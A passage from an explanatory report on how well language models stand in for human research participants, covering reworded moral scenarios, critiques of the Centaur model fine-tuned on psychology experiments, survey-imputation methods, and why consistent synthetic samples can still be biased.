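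People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. People disagreed widely about the new version, but with roughly 187 raters their average is accurate to within about 0.4 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap of more than five points between their average and the model's.

Several other pairs are just as easy to understand:

| Change to the scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
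|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course to win becomes running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats becomes setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself becomes paying them before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

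In eight of the 30 pairs, people's average rating switched between ethical and unethical. GPT-4o-mini's average never switched, although its rating of the rat traps moved considerably in the right direction.

| Rater | Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | – | – |
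| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The people in the first row provide a baseline. A surrogate that ignored every change and returned people's average rating of the original scenario would have a correlation of 0.54 with people on the reworded scenarios. Neither GPT model beat that baseline, and Llama and Centaur did only a little better. Centaur's fine-tuning made almost no difference here.

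The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios are also less impressive than they look. People's average ratings were between about 2.4 and 3.4 for the good acts and between about −2 and −3.5 for the bad acts. Rating every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would have given a correlation of 0.99.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a separate experiment that compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. Although the models' ratings correlated highly with people's, they clearly differed in 52 of the 60 situations. One model used only nine different scores for all 60, while people's averages took 57 different values.

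### Close in wording, far in meaning

Recall, interpolation and extrapolation all depend on how close a new case is to the cases seen in training, and a sentence can be close in wording but distant in meaning, or the reverse. The two prisoner scenarios share ten of their eleven words but describe nearly opposite acts. "She spent years trying to free innocent people from jail" shares only the word "to" with the original but means much the same thing. The scenario about guilty prisoners is therefore the more familiar case if closeness is measured by wording, and the sentence about innocent people in jail is more familiar if it is measured by meaning.

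Schröder and colleagues expect language models to rely on wording, and they cite earlier failures as support. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same surroundings (a film can be "good" or "bad"), and older models treated such pairs as very similar. The researchers also cite a study in which models had to infer what a character believes is inside a container. When the experimenters made the container transparent, so that the character could see the contents, the models failed to account for the change and gave absurd answers.

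The ratings fit this expectation, especially for the two GPT models, but they don't show that the models lacked relevant data. People have written a lot about killing rats and about whether guilty criminals should go free. A model that measured closeness by meaning would have found plenty of known cases near the reworded ones, so it could have handled many of these scenarios by interpolation. The models seem to have drawn on the wrong known cases, and they could make the same mistake on subjects their training data cover thoroughly.

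This makes it risky to adapt a question that has worked before. A food company might find that a surrogate correctly predicts interest in a yoghurt with no added sugar, then ask about one with no added fruit. Only one word has changed, but the second yoghurt has a quite different appeal.

Models can also change their answers when the meaning stays the same, as they did when the rules of the 11–20 game were translated. A good surrogate has to change its answer when people would and keep it when they wouldn't, and testing one of these abilities doesn't establish the other. Schröder and colleagues did not include, for comparison, scenarios reworded to keep the same meaning.

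### Were the reworded scenarios fair?

Three of the four researchers who wrote the 2023 study have since replied, with new collaborators, in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They object that some of the reworded scenarios hardly make sense. In one, someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". In another, someone closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. If people don't know how to interpret a scenario, their average rating is a poor target for a model.

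The team asked people how confusing they found each scenario. The reworded scenarios from the earlier study averaged 2.70 and their originals 1.45, where higher means more confusing. People also disagreed more about the reworded ones. The researchers then tested four models, whose ratings were 1.08 points further from people's on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. When the researchers adjusted for confusion and disagreement, the gap shrank to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant.

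With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap that remains after the adjustment runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so confusion and disagreement might account for all of the original gap or almost none of it. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can also be a sign that a scenario is hard to judge. A model's errors on hard scenarios should still count as failures.

Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They rewrote 72 of the published scenarios, changing how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the other person was, or whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios. People found the rewrites nearly as clear as the originals.

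| Model | Correlation with people, 72 originals | Correlation with people, 72 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The rewrites were new, so the models can't have memorised people's ratings of them. Yet the models' average error was only 0.08 points larger on the rewrites than on the originals, a difference that could easily be chance. This is good evidence that the match reported in 2023 did not depend entirely on recall.

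GPT-4o-mini was tested in both studies. Its correlation with people was 0.53 on one set of reworded scenarios and 0.94 on the other, so newer models alone don't explain the better result. The prompts differed somewhat, but most of the difference probably comes from the scenarios.

Clarity is one likely reason, and another is how far the changes moved people's verdicts. If a rewrite turns a small harm into a serious one, people's ratings drop but stay on the unethical side, so a model that missed the change would still be roughly right. Schröder and colleagues chose changes that often cancelled the point of the original. As a result, people's average ratings of the reworded scenarios lie close together, with an SD of about 1.3 compared with 2.9 for the originals. A high correlation is harder to reach when ratings vary less.

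But confusion can't be the whole explanation, because running on a marathon course is clearly not cheating, and GPT-4o-mini still rated it at −3.90. A better test would use many pairs this clear, in which changing a single word reverses people's judgment. Until someone runs that test on current models, the fairest reading is that models handle most sensible rewrites well, but at least some have failed badly when a small change in wording reversed the meaning.

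### Reading correctly and predicting people

Newer models may well stop making such mistakes. *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, by Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues, describes how GPT-3 made mistakes on scenarios that they had reworded to make harmless acts sound bad and harmful ones sound harmless. When they later gave the same scenarios to GPT-4, it got most of them right. Human evaluators also had a high error rate, often because they misread the text.

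A model used as a stand-in for people should predict their answers even when they misread a scenario. One scenario from Schröder and colleagues originally described helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection. In the new version, Person X helps him *into* a busy intersection. People still rated this as fairly ethical, at 1.76 on average, though they disagreed very widely. Some of them probably missed the changed word. A model that read every sentence perfectly would rate the act as appalling and get the human average wrong.

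Better prompts can fix some faults. Schröder and colleagues had already warned both people and models that odd wording was deliberate, and had given the models example ratings, so a simple warning is not enough. Dillion and colleagues had more success with a different fault, the lack of variety in models' answers. When they asked GPT-5 the same question 500 times, 54% of its answers would have had to change to match the spread of human ratings. When they asked it once for the percentage of people who would choose each rating, the figure fell to 27%. Asking for percentages improves the estimate of how much people disagree, but there is no obvious reason it would stop a model from misreading a scenario.

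A prompt that works may also stop working. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested GPT-4o many times on the trolley problem, the question of whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The answer was yes in 30% of runs. Nine days later, with the same model and prompt, it was yes in 14%.

GPT-5 was good at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing (a correlation of 0.81), so researchers could use it to remove unclear ones before a study. But the confidence it reported in its moral ratings had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how far those ratings were from people's, so low confidence isn't a reliable sign that the model has misjudged a scenario.

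## Centaur: a model fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments

Language models learn mostly from what people write, so an obvious way to make them better stand-ins for people is to train them on behavioural data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They say their model, Centaur, can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

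### Turning experiments into text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Some of the 160 experiments tested memory or category learning. Many were bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines and learn from the results which one pays best.

The researchers rewrote each person's session as one continuous text. In a gardening experiment, for example, the text explains the task, describes a tree's leaves and branches, records which key the person pressed to plant or reject it, gives the points earned, and moves on to the next tree.

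Centaur's base model is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The researchers left all of these unchanged and added a small correction to each layer of the network:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, Y is its output, W holds the original parameters and α sets the strength of the correction. The new parameters are in L₁, which has eight columns, and L₂, which has eight rows. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would hold 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together would hold 128,000. The researchers added 0.15% to the size of the model. They trained the model to predict only the human responses, not the surrounding text, and went through the data once because longer training led to overfitting.

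The score is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over N responses:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(cᵢ)

where p(cᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the response the person actually made. A model that gave this response a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and one that gave it 0.1 scores 2.30, so lower is better. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69.

### Four tests, each further from the training data

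Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The type of task (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

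For the first test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 means that it typically gave a person's actual response a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. The psychologists' models were at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted one set of parameters to everybody, while psychologists usually fit each person separately. The test also measured interpolation, since the held-out participants came from the same experiments as the participants in the training data.

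The second test changed the story in a well-known planning task. In the Psych-101 version, participants travel by spaceship to planets in search of treasure, and in the new version they ride magic carpets. The underlying choices are the same, so Centaur could succeed by interpolation if it matched the new wording to the familiar task. That ability is useful, because some models did badly on reworded moral scenarios.

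The third test added another option to a task with two slot machines. Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so the new task lies between the training tasks, at least in its number of options. The psychologists' model scored only a little better than an even guess among the three options, which would score 1.10.

Only the fourth test arguably measures extrapolation. The researchers deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101, then tested Centaur on questions based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). But Llama's original training data probably included many logic puzzles, so the task was new only relative to the fine-tuning data. The score is also weak in absolute terms. LSAT questions normally have five options, and giving each an equal probability scores 1.61. If every response in this experiment was a choice among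 five options, Centaur predicted the responses better than Llama did, but no better than guessing.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted behaviour well in six further experiments outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. It later did poorly in one such game, the 11–20 money request game.

### Predicting the next choice is easier than producing a session

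Before each prediction in these tests, Centaur received a record of everything the person had done so far. This made the task much easier, because people tend to repeat themselves.

Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and they swap after 50 of 100 rounds. A person chooses the first machine for 55 rounds, notices the change and chooses the second for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. But if the rule is used to generate all the choices after the first, it never changes machines, so it fails to reproduce the switch that the experiment was designed to study.

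Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use this kind of task to separate prediction from generation. In generation, the model receives only the instructions and then responds to its own earlier choices and their results, so errors can build up, as they did when the planets in a network's predictions fell into the sun.

The researchers first tested Centaur on the swapping machines. It predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played by itself it adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama's own play looked more like the reference behaviour. That reference came from a simulated learner, which moved its estimate of a machine's value halfway towards each new result, so the test doesn't directly compare Centaur with people.

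In the horizon task, which is in Psych-101, the experimenter dictates people's first four choices, and they then make either one or six freely. People explore more when they have six free choices, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a psychologists' model, but when it played the task itself, it didn't explore more with six. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101, people have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

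Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task by itself and reached a more favourable conclusion. Its average reward was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and they found that it did a similar amount of deliberate exploration. The similar rewards are weak evidence that Centaur plays as people do, since different strategies can earn the same amount. The findings about exploration are harder to reconcile because the two teams measured it differently, and nobody has yet shown which measure better describes Centaur's play.

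The distinction matters when a model stands in for people in a new setting, because there are no earlier choices to give it. A one-question survey avoids the build-up of errors, but it also leaves the model with no past behaviour to continue.

### Removing the instructions

If Centaur's predictions rest mainly on people's habits, they should stay accurate without information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer "J", or removed everything except the list of choices.

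Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when its instructions were removed or replaced with false ones. When it was given only the list of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. However, every alteration made its predictions worse, so it had been using some of the missing information.

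The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the text showed a person who was not pressing J every time, and the sensible prediction is that this person would keep ignoring it. The lists of choices are stronger evidence. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu likewise found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models without any description of the task. They attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices.

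A wider test gives a more mixed answer. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the texts of 27 experiments, using eight of the models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL before removal)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for an even guess. With two options, a model whose score worsened from 0.44 to 0.48 would keep 84% of its advantage over an even guess. R also averaged 0.84 when the researchers removed the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when they replaced details of what people saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape". When little but the choices remained, R was −0.26.

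Past choices are therefore not enough to predict behaviour in most of these experiments, although they may be enough in the few tasks the critics examined. The negative scores slightly overstate this, because the strange wording probably also misled the models. A model that had only lost information could still score zero by guessing evenly among the options. Oh and Gobet studied smaller models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself.

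The models could do without instructions because the record of the session showed what the task was and how the person approached it. A surrogate in a new setting has no such record and may have only the instructions to work from, so this result is less reassuring than it first appears.

### The replies from Centaur's developers

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers did not respond to its questions about the study by Liu and Ding. On the separate criticism that prediction isn't explanation, Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind. Binz hopes it can serve as a benchmark for such theories.

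*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reply on Centaur's accuracy. The team includes Eric Schulz and others who built Centaur, as well as Younes Strittmatter, who worked on the critical study by Namazova and colleagues. They accept that Centaur differs from people in some respects, but argue that an imperfect simulator can still help scientists find good theories.

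They tested this on choices between two products with up to five numerical ratings each. Language models proposed theories and designed experiments to tell them apart, Centaur answered in place of human participants, and the theory that did worse was replaced or revised. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one was typically off by about 14 percentage points when predicting the share of people who would choose a product. Two standard theories were off by 33 and 40 points. When the same process used human participants, its best theories were off by 13 points, but they had an advantage because the process had used these ten experiments to find them.

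This is a good use of a surrogate because the conclusions ultimately rest on human data. It also avoids Centaur's known weaknesses, since each choice was independent of the others, participants received no feedback, and Psych-101 already contained a version of the task with yes-or-no ratings. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments move far from the training data, a much more modest position than the claim about "any experiment".

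The main follow-up, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), introduces Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Its many contributors include Zhu, who had earlier criticised Centaur. The researchers used the dataset to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants, to reason or to process images.

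The further training nearly always made predictions of human choices worse, by an average of 0.11 SD for assistants and 0.14 SD for reasoning models. The gap between assistants and their base models has also grown, from 0.02 SD in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 SD in Qwen3.5, even though the base models have improved. The assistants' single most likely answer was also right less often, so less varied answers can't be the whole reason. Adding a person's age, education and other details to the prompt made almost no difference to predictions of that person's choices.

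The follow-up therefore gives researchers a reason to avoid the assistant models that most of them use as surrogates. It also tests Centaur more broadly. Centaur improved predictions on new tasks by an average of 0.28 SD (standard error 0.10), so the benefits of fine-tuning on human choices evidently carry over to some experiments outside the training data. But this test also measures how well the model predicts the next response, so it doesn't resolve the doubts about generated behaviour.

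### Training on social science experiments

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to studies in which people typically read something and then answer questions about it. Its dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. The model predicts a person's answer from their demographic details, the text they read and the question. It isn't given any of the person's earlier answers, so the task is closer to how most people use surrogates.

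The researchers converted every scale to run from 0 to 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers. In the hardest test, they trained on 170 studies and predicted the other 40.

| Source of the predicted answers, 40 unseen studies | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of every answer | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
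| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| Resampling the real answers | 0.125 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 26%, and the fine-tuned model did 13% better than GPT-4o. (Kolluri and colleagues give 36% and 15% in the published abstract.) The starting point was very low, however, because the original Qwen model did no better than spreading its answers evenly. It is fairer to say that the fine-tuned model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the score for an even spread and the best achievable score, while GPT-4o closed a little over a third.

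The accuracy of predictions for individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. This can happen when a model becomes more realistic about groups. If answers vary widely, always predicting the middle of the scale keeps individual errors small but gets the distribution wrong.

The gain was much larger for new conditions within known studies. The researchers trained a version of Llama on 75% of the conditions (the different texts or treatments that participants received) and tested it on the rest. The distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, lower than the 0.090 from resampling the real answers. For new questions within known studies, it fell by 49%.

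The model may have achieved the 71% without being able to predict the effect of a new treatment. It had already seen how other participants in the same study answered the same question. Most treatments in such studies move answers only slightly, so a model could score well by copying the distribution from another condition and ignoring the new treatment. Kolluri and colleagues did not compare their model with this simple method. A small distance between distributions also doesn't guarantee the right treatment effect, since a small error in each condition can be as large as the difference between them.

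### More people or more kinds of experiment

Adding more participants to experiments already in the training data improves a model less and less. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of participants while keeping all 160 experiments, their largest model's score improved by 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Kolluri and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first 10% of participants.

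Eight of Oh and Gobet's models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on Psych-101, but their scores on 18 unseen experiments from Psych-201 ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, although most of the 14 were much smaller than that model. The larger models probably did better because they had learned more from ordinary text, and training on experimental data could not replace that knowledge.

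Training on more varied human data improves predictions beyond the exact experiments in the training set, as Centaur's results on new tasks and the 40 unseen social science studies show. So far, though, the clearest successes are close to known cases, such as a third slot machine or a new condition in a familiar study, while there were large errors on the card-sorting test and the 11–20 game. This pattern fits interpolation over a wider range of cases better than the discovery of general principles of behaviour. A wide enough range would be sufficient for many users, but they would still need to know which cases fall outside it.

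Oh and Gobet suggest varying the number of experiments in the training data instead of the number of people. If predictions for a distant task improved steadily as unrelated experiments were added, that would be evidence of extrapolation. If they improved only when a similar experiment entered the data, the model would be filling in gaps between known cases.

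## Opinion surveys: missing answers, missing years and questions never asked

Survey researchers can control how unfamiliar a test case is. They can hide one person's answer, a whole year of answers to a question, or every answer anyone has given to it, and then check how well a model predicts what they hid. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) ran all three tests on the General Social Survey (GSS), which has questioned representative samples of Americans since 1972. The data cover 68,846 people, 3,699 questions and 33 rounds of interviews up to 2021. Kim and Lee reduced every answer to one of two categories, so "strongly agree" and "agree" both count as agreement.

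Real surveys are full of such gaps, because nobody will answer thousands of questions. The GSS has asked most of its questions only once or twice. Survey designers also tend to add a question only after the public becomes interested in an issue, when opinion may already have changed. Kim and Lee hoped to fill in the missing years and find out, for example, when support for same-sex marriage began to rise.

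### How the model combines a question, a person and a year

Kim and Lee use a language model only to process the survey questions. They don't give it persona prompts or have it answer as a respondent. The best of the three models they tried, Alpaca-7B, is a small open model from 2023 and far weaker than current ones. They left its parameters unchanged and trained an extra layer to condense its representation of each question into 50 numbers.

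Each respondent and each year also gets 50 numbers. These start random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts the known answers well. People with similar opinions end up with similar numbers.

The model joins the three lists into one list of 150 numbers, x₀, and passes it through three layers of the form

xₖ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₖxₖ + bₖ) + xₖ

Here xₖ is the input to layer k, Wₖ and bₖ are the layer's parameters, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The model uses multiplication because the effect of one feature often depends on another. Kim and Lee give the example of a question about vaccine mandates, where a person's ideology and an ongoing pandemic jointly affect the answer. A model that only added a score for ideology to a score for the year would give ideology the same effect in every year.

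Further layers turn the result into the probability that this person agrees in this year. To estimate public opinion, Kim and Lee average these probabilities, giving more weight to people the sample under-represents.

### Accuracy on the three tests

Kim and Lee measure accuracy for individuals by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gave a higher chance of agreement to a randomly chosen response that agreed than to a randomly chosen one that disagreed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

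| What the researchers hid | AUC |
|---|---|
| Scattered individual answers | 0.868 |
| All of one year's answers to a question | 0.862 |
| – when the model had answers from earlier and later years | 0.868 |
| – when it had answers only from earlier years | 0.852 |
| – when it had answers only from later years | 0.842 |
| Every answer to a question | 0.701 |

Filling in scattered missing answers is interpolation, which hardly requires a language model. Matrix factorisation, an older method that finds patterns in who agrees with what and ignores the wording of the questions, scored 0.856 on this task. Its score fell to 0.807 for missing years, so using the wording helped more when fewer answers were available.

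Kim and Lee tested missing years by hiding about a tenth of the combinations of question and year, chosen at random. When the model predicted answers to one question in 2010, it had already seen the same people's answers to most of the other questions in 2010. Accuracy barely fell even when the hidden year came after all the others, but the model was not predicting the future. A pollster who wants to know what people will think in four years' time has no answers from that year to work with.

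When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers for each year, the AUC only dropped from 0.857 to 0.849. These numbers probably mattered so little because the GSS draws a new sample for each round, so a respondent's own numbers already reflect the year of the interview.

Filling in a partly observed year is still useful to historians and sociologists. Kim and Lee also compared their estimates with other organisations' polls from years when the GSS had not asked the question, and report that the model did well there too.

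Accuracy fell sharply when the model had no human answers to a question. Harder questions can't explain the fall, because both tests hid each question in turn. The model evidently relied heavily on the record of how other people had answered. In the missing-year test, it still scored 0.720 after Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' numbers, which matched them to the wrong people. Knowing how Americans usually answer a question was therefore about as useful as knowing a good deal about the person but nothing about the usual answers.

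Even 0.701 may be too high an estimate for a new topic. The GSS asks questions in groups on the same subject, so hiding questions at random usually leaves some closely related questions in the training data. Kim and Lee raise a similar concern about their missing-year test. But scores on questions never asked varied widely between language models. RoBERTa-large, the smallest, scored 0.573, and GPT-J, with six billion parameters, scored 0.661. A much larger model might therefore do better than Alpaca.

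### Newer models on less familiar questions

More recent tests by Verasight, an American survey company, suggest that newer models still struggle with unfamiliar questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in finding that simulated respondents fail. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four experiments for the company that copied popular industry methods. One set of simulated respondents came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as large as 12.8 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not improve the answers, and some of these changes made them worse.

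Trump's approval rating differs from the harder questions in two ways, though. Pollsters publish it constantly, so a model can reproduce a recent figure. It also divides Americans by party, so a model can predict someone's answer from their party and little else. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the questions that surrogates approximate well as both frequently asked and highly polarised. A surrogate might do badly on a new question because the question is new, or because party is a poor guide to the answer.

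To separate the two, a researcher would need new questions that divide people by party and old ones that don't. Kim and Lee avoided the problem by testing the same questions with and without earlier answers, and found that accuracy was much lower without them. Their result makes it more likely that unfamiliarity causes part of the error that Morris and colleagues found, although Kim and Lee used a much older model of a different design.

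### Exaggerated differences between groups

Some errors appear even when a question is familiar. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested digital twins in 2026. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

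An accurate overall figure can conceal exaggeration of this kind. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and 70% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a policy, so overall support is 55%. A surrogate that puts support at 95% among Republicans and 15% among Democrats also gets 55% overall, although it is wrong by 25 points about each party. These errors wouldn't matter to a newspaper that wanted only the national figure, but they would badly mislead a campaign that wanted to know which Democrats it could win over.

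Verasight found a milder version of this pattern in its first study, according to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. Simulated samples came within four points of real ones on frequently asked political questions, but the average error within subgroups was 10 points, and in the smallest subgroups it could reach 30. Some of that error may be sampling noise in the human data, since a poll of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, but noise can't easily account for errors of 30 points.

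Pollsters often ask these questions, so the subgroup errors are mainly a bias and not a failure of extrapolation. Older research supports this. *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of such studies, describes one by Bisbee and colleagues that had ChatGPT 3.5 rate social and political groups as respondents to the American National Election Studies would. The researchers estimated how the ratings varied with people's characteristics. They found that 48% of these estimates were wrong, and some had the wrong sign. A company that asked such a surrogate whether older customers like a product more than younger ones do could get the answer backwards.

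One reason, Kim and Lee suggest, is that a language model may learn a group's typical opinion without learning how its members differ. If a persona prompt describes someone as a Republican, the model may give the answer that best distinguishes Republicans from other people, even though many real Republicans hold views that have little to do with their party.

### Twins of particular people

A digital twin should avoid this fault because it has far more information about the person, but the evidence is mixed. The interview-based twins of Joon Sung Park and colleagues scored 85% on survey questions. But Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Science News) that a newer study found digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

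A twin can score highly without any information about the person it represents. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A twin that always says yes is right 80% of the time. Park's measure divides that by the 90%, which gives a score of 89%. Researchers therefore have to compare the twin with a surrogate that lacks the interviews to find out whether they helped. *AI-generated survey data* notes that Park's twins showed no advantage in economic games, despite their good survey results.

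How much this matters depends on what the twin is for. If a company averages the answers of a thousand twins, errors about individuals may partly cancel out. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions proposals for twins that would negotiate, work or date on one person's behalf, where errors about that person would not be averaged out. A twin that gives the most common answer would poorly represent someone with uncommon tastes.

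### Why repeating a simulation doesn't validate it

Companies that can't check a surrogate against people may be tempted to run it again and see whether the answer changes. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the German research centre blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises a study by Steffen Jahn and colleagues that tested whether such consistency indicates accuracy. They surveyed people about plant-based alternatives to meat in three successive weeks, used ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini to create 21 simulated datasets, and compared 123 variables.

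The team generated simulated respondents in three ways. The simplest was to ask for a whole batch in a single prompt. Another was to generate them one after another, and the most elaborate was to create a varied set of personas and expand it into a larger sample.

| Source of the answers | Consistency across repeated surveys |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated in sequence | 0.75 |
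| Varied personas, then expanded | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best simulated samples were therefore about as consistent as the human ones. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the conditions. Better methods of generating respondents made the simulations much more repeatable but brought their answers only slightly closer to those of people.

The reason is that an estimate can be wrong in two separate ways, as a standard formula shows:

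average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the estimates are from the truth on average, and variance measures how much they scatter around their own average. Suppose 40% of people would buy a product, and three runs of a surrogate give 59%, 60% and 61%. The bias is 20 points, so bias² is 400, while the variance is about 0.7. Someone who sees only the three runs can calculate the variance but not the bias, because that requires knowing the true figure of 40%.

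Adding more simulated respondents doesn't remove bias. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the sampling error by about two-thirds, so almost all of the simulation's error must have been bias.

Plant-based meat has been on sale for years and people have written a great deal about it, so unfamiliarity with the topic doesn't obviously explain the mismatch that Jahn and colleagues found. The simulated samples may have reproduced what people write about such products rather than what a typical shopper thinks of them. But a comparison on one topic can't show how much worse the mismatch would be for a product nobody had heard of.

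### Which errors might be repairable

Defenders of surrogates can reply that many of these faults come from how developers train and prompt the models. One possible cause is the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. *AI-generated survey data* cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which compared language models' opinions with answers to Pew surveys and found that training on human feedback made the match worse. Binz and colleagues later found a similar loss of accuracy in predictions of people's choices in experiments. Researchers could avoid some of this loss by using models without this training.

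That would probably not be enough, because Santurkar and colleagues also found that the opinions of every human subgroup they examined were more representative of Americans overall than those of any model, including the models without the extra training.

Near-unanimous answers may be easier to fix, because asking a model for percentages instead of single answers can reveal more of the disagreement, as it did with GPT-5's moral ratings. Exaggerated differences between groups are harder to fix if the model's percentage estimates are also stereotyped. Researchers can correct some biases statistically, but they need a sample of human answers to do so.

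Another defence is that surveys of real people are an imperfect benchmark. CMOtech UK, a trade publication, reports on a study involving Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences. The researchers ran the same survey on several online platforms, with the same recruitment targets and weighting, but voting intention differed by as much as 20 points between platforms. On most questions, Electric Twin's simulated audience fell within the range of the human results.

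The disagreement between platforms is a problem for anyone who treats a single online poll as the truth. But it also creates a wide range that a surrogate's estimate can easily fall within. If a party has 30% support on one platform and 50% on another, any estimate between those figures is within the range, and some of them will be far from the actual level of support. Researchers need to compare surrogates with the best human data, such as Pew's, or with something that pollsters don't control, such as an election result.

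### Opinions that change after the training cut-off

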